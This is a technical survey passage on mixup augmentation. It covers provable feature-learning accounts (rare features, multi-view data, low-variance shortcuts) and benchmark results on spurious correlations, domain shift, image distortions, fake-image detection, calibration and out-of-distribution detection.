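A classifier can recognise a duck in a photograph by its bill, its feet or the water around it. The smoothness penalty and the mixed labels both concern the function a network computes, but they do not show which of these patterns it relies on. Several theories of mixup therefore track individual features, meaning patterns in the input that help tell classes apart, through training in models simple enough to analyse with proofs.

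### Labels that don't match the blend

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, first tested the usual explanation that mixup works because it makes a network behave linearly between examples. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 without crops, flips or weight decay, and drew separate mixing weights for the images and the labels. Both draws lay between 0.5 and 1, so the image with more weight still had the label with more weight, but the proportions no longer matched. The networks still improved on ERM by about as much as with ordinary mixup. Fixing the image weight at 0.7 and the label weight at 0.8 also worked.

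This result qualifies the 2017 ablation, in which averaging the inputs and smoothing the labels separately lost most of mixup's gain. The ablation spread each label over all classes, whereas here the label covered only the two classes in the blend. Which classes share the label apparently matters more than the exact proportions, at least without the usual augmentation.

### Rare features and memorised noise

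The team's explanation starts with features that few training examples contain. For example, most cows in a training set might be brown and only a few black. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping a photograph, doesn't change a cow's colour, so it can't make up for the shortage of black cows.

In their model, an example belongs to one of two classes, say cows and horses, and consists of $P$ patches, each a list of $d$ numbers:

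- One patch holds the feature that identifies the class. For cows this is the common feature $v$ with probability 1 − ρ and the rare feature $v'$ with probability ρ. Horses have their own pair, $u$ and $u'$.
- A few patches hold faint copies of $v$ or $u$, picked at random, so they often point to the wrong class.
- The remaining patches hold random noise, which is different in every example.

All four features have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The network has a set of weight vectors $w_{k,r}$ for each class $k$, and its score for the class is

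$$F_k(x) = \sum_p \sum_r \big(w_{k,r}\cdot x^{(p)}\big)^2$$

A training step changes each weight vector in proportion to $(w\cdot x^{(p)})\,x^{(p)}$. The response to a pattern therefore grows in proportion to its current size. The growth rate is roughly the share of examples that contain the pattern, multiplied by the pattern's squared length.

The proof sets ρ at about $n^{-3/4}$ and the squared length of a noise patch at about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The table gives the resulting values for 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

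| Pattern | Share of examples | Squared length | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise patch of one example | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rare feature | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

Under ERM, the network learns the common features first. It then still has to fit the ten or so examples with a rare feature, and it memorises their noise ten times faster than it learns the feature. Once the memorised noise is enough to classify these examples, their loss falls and the gradient fades, so the network's response to the rare feature stays near its random starting value.

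A new example of a black cow contains noise that the network has not memorised. The network's prediction then depends on the faint copies, which are as likely to indicate a horse as a cow. Zou, Cao and colleagues prove that ERM's error rate is at least ρ/2.01, which means it gets nearly half of the examples with a rare feature wrong.

### How mixing brings the rare feature into the gradient

Mixup blends each black cow with many brown ones. When the common feature $v$ and the rare feature $v'$ occupy the same patch, the blended patch is $\lambda v + (1-\lambda)v'$. If a weight vector responds to the common feature with 0.5 and to the rare one with 0.001, and λ = 0.7, its response to the blended patch is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.35. The training step then moves the weight vector along the rare feature by an amount proportional to 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105, compared with 0.001 for an unblended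 black cow. With mixup, the response to the rare feature therefore grows with the response to the common one and no longer depends on its own tiny value.

Blending black cows with horses could wrongly teach the horse weights to respond to black cows, but the effects cancel early in training, when the network still gives every blend a 50% chance of being a horse. A blend of 70% common horse and 30% black cow has a horse label of 0.7, so a training step raises the horse weights' response to the black-cow feature in proportion to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The mirror blend, with 30% horse, has a label of 0.3 and lowers the response by the same amount. The effects of blending two cows don't cancel this way, because the label is 1 for cow whatever λ is.

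The rare feature's response ends up at about ρ times that of the common feature, or 0.001 with 10,000 examples. The faint copies have a strength of only about $1/n$, or 0.0001, and the network squares its responses, so the rare feature outweighs a faint copy by about 100 to 1. Under these assumptions, Zou, Cao and colleagues prove that the test error under mixup falls almost to zero.

The theorem guarantees this low error at some point during training, but not necessarily at the end. It also assumes a fixed λ, training on all $n^2$ pairs at every step, and patches with more than $n^6$ numbers. A smaller experiment showed the same pattern with 300 examples, 10% of which had the rare feature, and patches of 2,000 numbers. ERM learned the common feature well but learned the rare feature much less than mixup did.

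Mixup's benefit comes early because the cancellation holds only while the scores are near zero. By the time the network has learned the common feature, it also responds to the rare one, and further training on unblended examples only strengthens what it has learned. The team therefore proposed switching mixup off partway through training. On CIFAR-10 with crops, flips and weight decay, switching it off three quarters of the way through gave higher accuracy than using it throughout for all four networks tested. The gain was largest for the two simpler networks, LeNet and VGG-16.

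That result fits the theory but could also have another explanation, since stopping mixup early would also limit the damage that wrong mixed labels do in long training. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) recommends nearly the reverse schedule, with mixup off for the first 10 epochs. It argues that blends are too hard for a new network and leave the activations in its last hidden layer disordered. The two proposals may be compatible, because in the model of cows and horses, a short start with ERM teaches mainly the common features, and mixing can still help the network learn the rare ones if it begins before the network memorises the noise.

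*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) extends the account to other augmentations. In its model, Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, sometimes removes the noise that the network would memorise under ERM, so the network learns somewhat rarer features. CutMix leads the network to learn all the features by making it respond almost equally to every patch.

### Two useful features in every example

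A network can also ignore a feature that every example contains. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, study classes with two features each, either of which is enough to classify an example. In their simplest model, an example of class $y$ is

$$x = \beta\, v_{y,1} + (1-\beta)\, v_{y,2}$$

with β drawn evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. For a bird, $v_{y,1}$ might be the bill and $v_{y,2}$ the feet, so a photograph that shows the bill clearly shows the feet less well. The team analyses midpoint mixup, in which λ is always one half.

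Suppose a linear classifier gives the bill of each class a weight of 10 and the feet a weight of 0. A gull with β = 0.8 scores 8 for waterbird and 0 for landbird, and a sparrow with β = 0.3 scores 3 for landbird and 0 for waterbird. The classifier gets both birds right, and ERM can lower the loss further by raising the weight on the bill. An even blend of the two birds scores 4 for waterbird and 1.5 for landbird, which gives waterbird a probability of 92%. The blended label is 50% waterbird, so the loss is 1.33, while the lowest possible loss for that label is 0.69.

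If bill and feet both have a weight of 10, every bird scores 10 for its own class, since β and 1 − β add up to 1. The blend then scores 5 for each class and reaches the minimum loss. Only equal weights achieve this for every pair, so a network trained with midpoint mixup has to learn both features.

Chidambaram and colleagues study a two-layer network on a harder version of the data. They count a feature as learned if the network still classifies an example correctly when the other feature is removed. They prove that ERM classifies every training example correctly but learns exactly one feature for almost every class. The random starting weights slightly favour one feature, and training amplifies the lead. Once that feature is enough for a low loss, the gradient becomes too small for the network to learn the other. Midpoint mixup also classifies every training example correctly, but it learns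 both features for every class because the loss on blended examples stays high until the lagging feature catches up.

Learning both features matters when one that the network relies on disappears at test time. It makes no difference to accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, where one feature is enough.

The proof holds only when λ is exactly one half. With any other distribution of λ, a linear model that weights the features equally does not reach the minimum loss. The team expects mixup with an ordinary distribution of λ to learn the features almost equally, but has not proved it.

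They tested this by adding a second image to each training image in extra colour channels. They paired each class with one other class and took the second image from that class, so it predicted the label as well as the real image did. They multiplied the real image by a random number γ between 0 and 1 and the second image by 1 − γ. They left the extra channels blank in the test data. The table gives the error of a ResNet-18 in per cent, averaged over five runs.

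| Training | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.55 | 27.77 | 69.28 |
| Midpoint mixup | 14.84 | 22.29 | 53.61 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 9.66 | 18.52 | 53.42 |

Mixup cut the error by up to 16 points, and ordinary mixup did better than the midpoint version that the theorem covers. But the test has the same trade-off between features that the theory assumes. In versions that used random vectors as the misleading feature, or added the feature to the image rather than placing it in separate channels, test errors rose almost to the level of guessing. These features were too easy to learn for a useful comparison, so mixup may not help when a shortcut is simpler than the task.

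### Soft labels and steady features

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, show that mixup can also drop the more useful feature. In their model, the inputs of two classes have a low-variance part, such as a fixed background, and a high-variance part, such as the object itself. They compare linear classifiers trained using ERM with weight decay, label smoothing and mixup.

Suppose the background is always +1 for class A and −1 for class B. The object is +2 or +6 for class A and −2 or −6 for class B, equally often, so it separates the classes better. To give every example a score of at least 2.2 for its own class, a classifier needs a weight of 2.2 if it uses only the background, or 1.1 if it uses only the object. Weight decay penalises the square of the weight, so the penalty for using the object is a quarter as large.

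Label smoothing reverses the preference. If the correct class has a label of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a score of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and rises on either side. A weight of 2.2 on the background gives every example this score, for a loss of 0.325. With the object alone, the best weight is about 0.51, which gives the correct class a probability of 73% on some examples and 96% on others, for an average loss of 0.381. Even a small weight on the object makes the scores uneven, so the best classifier gives the object no weight.

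Under mixup the target changes with λ, but for a given λ and pair of classes it is again a single number. Uneven scores therefore raise the loss in the same way. The formal result bounds $w_H$, the weights on the high-variance part:

$$\text{ERM with weight decay: } \lVert w_H\rVert^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \qquad\quad \text{Mixup: } \lVert w_H\rVert \le C\,\lVert \Sigma_L\rVert$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\Sigma_L$ measures how much the low-variance part varies within classes. As that variation shrinks to zero, so does mixup's weight on the object. Only the ERM bound requires that, for every direction in the low-variance part, some direction in the high-variance part separates each example better. The mixup bound holds for every symmetric distribution of λ except the one that turns mixup into ERM.

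For any network, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that the mixup loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the predictions among blends with the same classes and the same λ. This bound favours steady predictions but doesn't determine which feature the network uses to make them. A flexible network could in principle make steady predictions from a varied object.

This principle also reconciles the earlier results with this one. In the bill-and-feet model, a single feature gives uneven scores, while the two together give a constant score. In the cow model, the common and rare features are identical in every example that has them, and only the noise varies. In both cases, mixup leads the network to learn the useful features because they make its predictions steadier.

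Chidambaram and Ge tested the failure with logistic regression on pairs of CIFAR classes, such as aeroplanes and cars. In the training images, they set one colour value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and they left the test images unchanged. Test error was high at all 20 values of α they tried, from 0 to 8, but much lower with every nonzero weight-decay setting. Results were similar for a two-layer network on handwritten digits whose faint background colour depended on the digit, with the colours reassigned at test time.

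The mixup settings included α = 0, which is ERM without weight decay, so these experiments show that mixup fails to remove a shortcut, not that it creates one. The experiments' design also favours weight decay, which works only if the background colours are faint, because a network can use a strong colour to separate the classes even with small weights. On Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are not faint, much stronger weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy.

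### Mixing across environments

These models assume that all the training data come from one source, whereas invariant learning uses data from several environments to find features that predict the label in all of them. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* analyses invariant learning with Landau theory, a theory of phase transitions from physics. It treats the weight on a feature like the strength of a magnet, which stays at zero until conditions pass a threshold.

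In the two-weight model described earlier, with β for the product of the weights and μ for the strength of weight decay, training settles at

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max(|c|-\mu,\ 0)}{q}$$

where $c$ and $q$ are the two averages that mixing changes, the average product of input and label over all environments and the average squared input. The network learns a feature only if $|c|$ exceeds μ.

Suppose mixup pairs examples from different environments, and both inputs and labels average zero in each environment. With α = 1, mixup shrinks $c$ and $q$ by a third, which has the same effect as raising μ by half. For example, suppose a shortcut has an average $c$ of 0.7, a stable feature has $c = 0.5$ in every environment, $q = 1$ and μ = 0.2. ERM then gives the shortcut a weight of 0.5 and the stable feature 0.3, while mixup gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Mixup therefore cuts the stable feature's weight by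 a third but the shortcut's by only a fifth. Variation in the shortcut's $c$ between environments doesn't affect these weights, because the formula uses only the average.

A true invariance penalty adds a term for the feature's sensitivity to the environment, γ, with a strength κ:

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(|c|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\kappa\gamma)},\ 0\big)}{q}$$

If κγ is 3 for the shortcut and 0 for the stable feature, the shortcut's weight drops to zero and the stable feature's weight stays at 0.3.

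An experiment with handwritten digits supports this. It used the same task and share of wrong labels as Colored MNIST, but replaced the colour with a bright marker in the corner. The marker was positively correlated with the label in four training environments and negatively correlated with it in testing. The experiment measured AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and reading every digit perfectly would give about 0.75.

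ERM scored 0.22, and a penalty on differences between the environments' average features raised this to 0.73 when all environments contained the same digit images. When each environment contained different images, two of the other penalties reached only about 0.55, and mixup responded strongly to the marker at every strength tested, as did ERM and group DRO.

The formula gives the weights that a two-weight model has at the end of training. It doesn't describe how a network first learns a feature, so it can't confirm or rule out the gain for rare features.

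### Predictions for shifted data

The rare-feature theory predicts that mixup helps most when a rare variant becomes common. If half of the cows and horses after deployment carry a rare feature, ERM should get about 25% of all examples wrong, and mixup almost none. This prediction assumes that misleading cues are faint. But a waterbird on land has a full-strength land background, the common cue for the other class. In the example with 10,000 images, the network responds to the rare feature about a thousandth as strongly as to a common one, so the background would determine the prediction. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect mixup to help on the rarest group of Waterbirds.

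When a cue disappears at test time, such as a bird's feet hidden in long grass, the multi-view theory predicts that mixup helps if the network has also learned the bill. That depends on the two features having traded off against each other in training. A scanner tint or corner marker that looks the same in every image of a class doesn't trade off with any other feature. In that case, the low-variance result predicts that mixup leads the network to rely on the cue, and according to the Landau account, pairing images from different hospitals at random doesn't change this.

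In real photographs, it is harder to tell whether the background or the bird gives the steadier score, because water backgrounds range from open sea to reed beds and birds vary in shape and pose. The theories predict opposite effects of mixup depending on the answer, and only measurements on shifted test sets can settle the question.

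## Mixing random pairs when the test data differ from the training data

Vanilla mixup pairs examples without regard to class or domain. It usually helps when the test images are distorted versions of the kind seen in training. Its gains on new domains are small and uneven, and it does almost nothing against spurious correlations.

### Why the shortcut survives mixing

In the version of Colored MNIST that Yao and colleagues use, a digit's colour matches its class in 80% of the training images. Let $y$ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Let $c$ be +1 for the colour that usually goes with the first class and −1 for the other colour. When the classes are equally common, $y$ and $c$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is the average of $cy$. This product is +1 for 80% of the images and −1 for 20%, so the correlation between colour and class is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

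Now blend two images drawn independently. The colour of one image carries no information about the class of the other, so only products within the same image contribute to the covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(\tilde{c}, \tilde{y}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\big]\,\text{Cov}(c, y)$$

Mixing multiplies the variances of $\tilde{c}$ and $\tilde{y}$, and their covariance, by the same factor, (α + 1)/(2α + 1). At α = 1 the factor is 2/3, so both variances fall to 0.67 and the covariance falls to 0.4. The correlation is still 0.4/0.67 = 0.6. The factor cancels for every α and every feature, useful or spurious.

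Yao and colleagues use this result to analyse a linear model trained with squared error on unlimited data. In this setting, vanilla mixup gives the same weights as ERM, and therefore the same worst-group error. This agrees with Hanselle and colleagues' exact formula, in which the best ERM line also minimises the mixup loss.

The result also holds for non-linear models that see only the colour. The average label of images with colour $c$ is $0.6c$, so the average label of blends with colour $\tilde{c}$ is $0.6\tilde{c}$. A flexible model of this kind would therefore learn to give an unblended digit an 80% chance of belonging to the class that matches its colour, exactly as under ERM.

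Counting the pairs shows what random blending teaches about colour:

| Pair of training images | Share of pairs | What changes along the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same colour | 34% | Neither colour nor label |
| Different classes, each in its usual colour | 32% | Colour and label together |
| Same class, different colours | 16% | Colour only |
| Different classes, same colour | 16% | Label only |
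| Different classes, each in its unusual colour | 2% | Colour and label, in opposite directions |

Blending pairs that differ only in colour or only in label could teach a network that the two are separate. These make up 32% of all pairs, but pairs in which colour and label change together are just as common. On Waterbirds, only about 10% of random pairs differ in background or class alone, while 32% differ in both, with each class on its usual background. LISA, Yao and colleagues' method, draws only pairs that differ in either the label or the colour or background, but not both.

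Random pairing also gives every example the same average weight as ERM does, so the 56 waterbirds on land still supply about 1% of the training signal. The average label doesn't change either. A network trained with mixup therefore learns the same class frequencies as one trained by ERM, and would need the same correction for the new frequencies under label shift.

The calculation doesn't determine how a deep network divides its reliance between the colour and the shape of the digit. That takes experiments.

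### Results on datasets with a shortcut

Yao and colleagues ran vanilla mixup as a control for LISA, to check whether LISA's gains came only from more varied data. They started from pretrained networks, drew λ from Beta(2, 2) and ran each method three times. For each dataset, the control used the kind of mixing that suited LISA, so "vanilla mixup" covers pixel blending, CutMix and hidden-layer mixup. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread over the runs. The correlation column shows how strongly domain and label are linked, from 0 to 1.

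| Dataset | Correlation | Kind of mixing | ERM, worst group | Vanilla mixup, worst group | ERM, average | Vanilla mixup, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.60 | Mixup | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3.1 ± 2.4 | 27.8 ± 1.9 | 32.6 ± 3.1 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | Mixup | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 56.2 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.2 | 81.0 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 0.31 | CutMix | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 46.4 ± 0.5 | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 95.8 ± 0.0 |
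| CivilComments | 0.87 | Hidden-layer mixup | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 67.2 ± 1.2 | 92.2 ± 0.1 | 90.8 ± 0.8 |

On Colored MNIST, the colour is misleading for 90% of the test images, and a classifier that used only colour would get all of them wrong. Mixup's worst-group accuracy of 3.1% is hardly better than that, and far below the 50% expected from guessing.

On Waterbirds, mixup lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points and average accuracy by 16 points. If the average weights the groups by their shares in training, as in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, the network must also have become less accurate on a common group, because the two rare groups make up only 5% of the training set. The strong mixing (α = 2) may be part of the cause, since it also did badly on TinyImageNet without any shift.

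The difference on CelebA is smaller than the spread of the ERM runs. CivilComments is the exception, where mixup gains 11.2 points in the worst group and loses 1.4 points on average. The strength of the correlation doesn't explain this gain, since the correlation in Waterbirds is equally strong. CivilComments is the only text dataset of the four, the only one with hidden-layer mixup, and the only one trained for just three epochs. Any of these differences could be responsible.

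A second control balanced the number of training examples in each group, which removes the spurious correlation. Vanilla mixup then scored higher than ERM on all three image datasets: 74.3% against 73.7% on Colored MNIST, 88.2% against 88.1% on Waterbirds and 88.9% against 86.1% on CelebA. The first two gaps are too small to mean much without a measure of spread. But mixup did no harm on balanced groups, so its lower score than ERM on the original Waterbirds data depends on the imbalance.

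Yao and colleagues also tested whether mixup makes a network ignore the domain. They trained a simple classifier to predict each image's domain from the network's raw scores. This classifier should be less accurate when the scores depend less on the domain. On Colored MNIST, it predicted the colour correctly 82.9% of the time with the ERM network and 92.3% with the mixup network. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was nearly the same for both, at 95.0% with ERM and 94.5% with mixup. On the hospital images of Camelyon17 and on MetaShift, it was slightly more accurate with the mixup network.

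With mixup, the variance of the test loss across domains fell from 12.05 to 0.28 on Colored MNIST and from 1.88 to 0.27 on MetaShift. Accuracy barely changed on either dataset, so mixup is more likely to have made the network less certain of its wrong answers than to have made it treat the domains more alike. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, so the loss in the worst domain falls even if the network makes the same mistakes.

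### New hospitals, reviewers and backgrounds

In a domain shift, the test data come from domains that are absent from training, so a shortcut need not be the main problem. Yao and colleagues tested five datasets with such shifts. The test data are tumour images from a new hospital in Camelyon17 and satellite images from later years in FMoW. In RxRx1, the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments cells received, and the test images come from new laboratory batches. In Amazon, the task is to predict the star ratings of reviews by people who are not in the training set. In MetaShift, the training images show cats and dogs in some settings, such as cats on sofas and beds, and the test images show both animals on shelves.

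| Dataset | What the score measures | ERM | Vanilla mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 71.2 ± 5.3 |
| FMoW | Accuracy on the worst region | 32.8 ± 0.45 | 34.2 ± 0.45 |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 26.5 ± 0.5 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |
| MetaShift | Worst-group accuracy | 52.1 ± 0.4 | 51.3 ± 0.7 |

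On Camelyon17, ten runs of each method varied by five or six points, so a difference of 0.9 points is not meaningful. Mixup's gain of 1.4 points on FMoW is larger than the spread across runs, but in their main comparison Yao and colleagues report a slightly different ERM result, 32.3 ± 1.25, whose spread is almost as large as the gain. Mixup's drops on Amazon and MetaShift are about the size of the spread.

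The only clear difference is a 3.4-point loss on RxRx1. The ERM network correctly classifies only 35.9% of new images from familiar batches, so it struggles with this task even without a shift. In the speech and ImageNet tests, mixup also hurt the smallest networks, which had trouble fitting ordinary examples. The number of classes may also be a factor. With 1,139 treatments, nearly every random pair combines two different ones, and their effects on a cell can be subtle.

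DomainBed gives a broader comparison, with scores averaged over the hidden domains. Its version of mixup pairs examples from different domains, as *HMOE* (2022) points out, but does not restrict their classes. It is therefore close to vanilla mixup but not identical. The first three rows of the next table come from *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) and the last two from *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022), both of which ran ERM and mixup on DomainBed.

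| Dataset | What changes between domains | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | The photo collection | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| Office-Home, second comparison | Style of picture | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| TerraIncognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The Office-Home gain seems real, since mixup was ahead on all four hidden domains in the second comparison, by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The TerraIncognita gain comes entirely from one camera location, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to 59.6%. ERM's accuracy there varied by 4.4 points between runs, so a large part of the gain could be chance. On the other three locations, mixup was level with ERM or up to 1.8 points behind.

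How experimenters choose the settings matters more than the method. Averaged over all seven datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 67.1% for mixup when they chose settings on held-out data from the training domains, 63.6% when they left out one training domain at a time, and 69.0% when they used data from the hidden domain itself. This 5.4-point range is several times the gap between mixup and ERM on most datasets. Most of it comes from Colored MNIST, where mixup scored 31.2% with the leave-one-out method and 58.4% with data from the hidden domain. In the standard setting, mixup scored 51.9% on Colored MNIST, about the same as guessing.

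Mixup may compare better with other methods when the network has stronger pretraining. *HMOE* repeated the benchmark with a more strongly pretrained ResNet-50, and mixup ranked second among all the methods compared. As the table shows, a method near the top can still be only a point or two ahead of ERM.

Mixup helps little on a different domain when all the training data come from a single one. Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization with Model-aware Parametric Batch-wise Mixup*, compared nine augmentation methods on networks trained only on the photographs in PACS. Mixup had the lowest average accuracy across paintings, cartoons and sketches, at 31.0%. Cutout reached 36.7%, and a method that applies simulated visual corruptions reached 48.2%. On cartoons, mixup scored 17.0%, while random guessing among the seven classes would score about 14%.

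When models were trained on DomainNet's real photographs, mixup again came last with 24.0%, though CutMix and Cutout were at most 0.2 points ahead. These comparisons include no ERM baseline, so they don't show that mixup does harm, but they do show that it is less effective than methods that change the style of the pictures. A blend of two photographs still has the colour and texture of a photograph and doesn't resemble a sketch.

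Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *FIXED* that vanilla mixup blends class features and domain features without distinguishing them, which is a risk when the data span several domains. For example, a sketched horse may lie closer to a sketched dog than to a photographed horse. A blend of a photographed horse and a sketched dog can then land among the examples of one class while its label is split between two. This is a form of manifold intrusion caused by differences between domains. To avoid it, they train features from which a second network cannot identify the domain, and mix those. They report that this method beat the best alternative by 6.5% on average at recognising human activities from sensor data.

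### Distorted images

The evidence for mixup is better on distortions such as blur and fog, which change how a familiar object looks. Mixup beat ERM on distorted CIFAR photographs in tests by Hanselle and colleagues and by Verma and colleagues.

The type of distortion affects the gain. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on blended CIFAR-100 images to copy the predictions of a larger "teacher" network, a method called distillation. They then tested the networks on images with six kinds of distortion at five strengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the greatest strength for a baseline network and two of the distilled networks.

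| Test images | Baseline | Distilled from a weak teacher | Distilled from a strong teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 81.1 | 81.1 | 86.3 |
| Fog | 46.9 | 53.2 | 64.9 |
| Low contrast | 26.9 | 51.3 | 65.9 |
| Motion blur | 47.1 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| JPEG compression | 42.1 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| Random noise | 6.1 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| Pixelation | 19.5 | 14.1 | 18.1 |

The weak teacher did not improve accuracy on undistorted images, but its student was almost twice as accurate as the baseline on low-contrast ones. Medina and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that blends are smooth, so they resemble fog and low contrast more than noise or coarse blocks of colour. Carratino and colleagues' analysis gives a more exact reason for the gain on low-contrast images. Mixup is equivalent to training on images moved towards the average image, with noise added. Lowering the contrast also moves every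 pixel towards an average, so a network trained on blends has already seen something similar.

It is unclear whether mixing itself caused these gains, because Medina and colleagues describe the baseline as trained with mixup in one place and without it in another. If the baseline used mixup, the gains in the table come from the teacher. The direct comparisons by Hanselle and colleagues and Verma and colleagues are therefore better evidence for mixup, though they show smaller gains.

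### Fake images from new generators

Detecting AI-generated images is a practical case of domain shift, because a detector must soon classify images from generators that did not exist when it was trained. In *HiMix*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 162,000 real photographs and 162,000 images from one generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, then tested it on images from eight generators. Adding blends of real and fake images to the training raised average accuracy from 89.1% to 97.6%, the largest gain from any part of the method.

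Their blending differs from vanilla mixup in two ways. Each pair consists of one real and one fake image, and the blend is always labelled "fake". The label makes sense because the blend still contains traces of the generator. It also moves the decision boundary towards the real images. The best α was 0.1, and accuracy fell when α was 1 or above. At α = 0.1, about four blends in ten are at least 90% real, and the network must still learn to classify them as fake.

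Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to where unfamiliar fakes lie among the network's features. In a two-dimensional plot of those features, images from unseen generators often fell between the real images and the familiar fakes, where the detector was unsure, and blends filled this gap. Such plots can distort distances, so they are weak evidence, but the explanation fits the general result that mixup constrains a network only between its training examples. Blending could not cover new fakes that lay beyond the familiar ones.

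A detector that learns to label nearly real images as fake might raise more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the real images in their main test set counted as fake. On real images from two other collections, the false-alarm rates were 0.75% and 1.13%, lower than for the two competing detectors they tested. But the method did worse than the best earlier detector on Midjourney images, reaching 91.9% compared with 96.0%.

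The gain doesn't carry over to standard mixup, which would give these blends soft labels. A blend of 90% real and 10% fake would get a label of 0.9 for "real", and the network would learn to rate inputs with weak traces of a generator as mostly real.

### Confidence on familiar and shifted data

Mixup lowers a network's confidence because its blended examples have soft labels. This tends to improve calibration, since networks trained by ERM are usually overconfident, but it worsens the calibration of a network that is already underconfident.

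Medina and colleagues' distillation results include both cases. The table compares small CIFAR-100 networks that learned from the same teachers with and without blended images. Calibration errors are in per cent.

| Teacher | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| ResNet152V2 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The first three students were overconfident without mixing, and mixing brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. The student of ConvNeXt-Tiny was underconfident without mixing, with 79.6% accuracy and 76.6% average confidence. Mixing widened this gap by raising accuracy to 81.1% but confidence only to 77.5%. Medina and colleagues' claim that mixing always lowered the calibration error is therefore wrong for this teacher.

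Their figure for mixup without a teacher cannot be right either. They report 81.05% accuracy, an average confidence of 91.2% and a calibration error of 4.8%. The calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 10.2 points here.

A shift in the data lowers accuracy, often by more than it lowers confidence. Mixup's lower confidence then becomes an advantage, as in Hanselle and colleagues' test on distorted images, where mixup reduced the calibration error. For the same reason, Carratino and colleagues' uncorrected mixup network was better calibrated on ImageNetV2 than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was underconfident on the ordinary photographs, but its low confidence better matched its lower accuracy on ImageNetV2.

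The benefit has a limit. On ImageNet-A, where the same network was almost always wrong, it was still badly overconfident.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

In OOD detection, unlike OOD generalisation, the classifier should flag images that belong to none of its classes instead of labelling them. This requires familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones on some measure, such as confidence, and good calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee that they will. If mixup lowers confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, calibration can improve while detection gets worse.

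RegMixup, a 2022 method by Pinto, Yang and colleagues, grew out of this problem. They observed that networks trained with mixup give uncertain predictions for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Instead of replacing the ordinary loss with the mixup loss, they add the two together:

$$\ell\big(f(x_i),\ y_i\big) + \eta\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),\ \tilde{y}\big)$$

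Here η sets the weight of the blended example. The first term trains the network to be confident on real images, and the second trains it to be uncertain on blends of them. They reported higher accuracy than mixup and, in most of their tests, better uncertainty estimates on shifted data and better OOD detection.

Later comparisons also show a weakness in plain mixing. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares how training recipes affect OOD detection. With familiar images as the positive examples, the network trained with mixup had an average AUC of 84.1% and the one trained with CutMix 79.7%. Several other augmentations, including methods that change image texture, gave between 87% and 89%. Each average has a spread of about 8 to 12 points, so the ranking can differ from one test to another.

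Mixup can also hurt a network that is already good at detecting unfamiliar images. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2, a large image network pretrained without labels. They scored each new image by how close its features were to those of ImageNet training images. They then measured the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

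Without further training, DINOv2 mistook 29.3% of the unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning it with vanilla mixup increased the overall size of its features and worsened detection. They argue that the pretrained network already separates some classes well, and that strong blends of these classes fill the empty space around them, where unfamiliar images would otherwise stand out.

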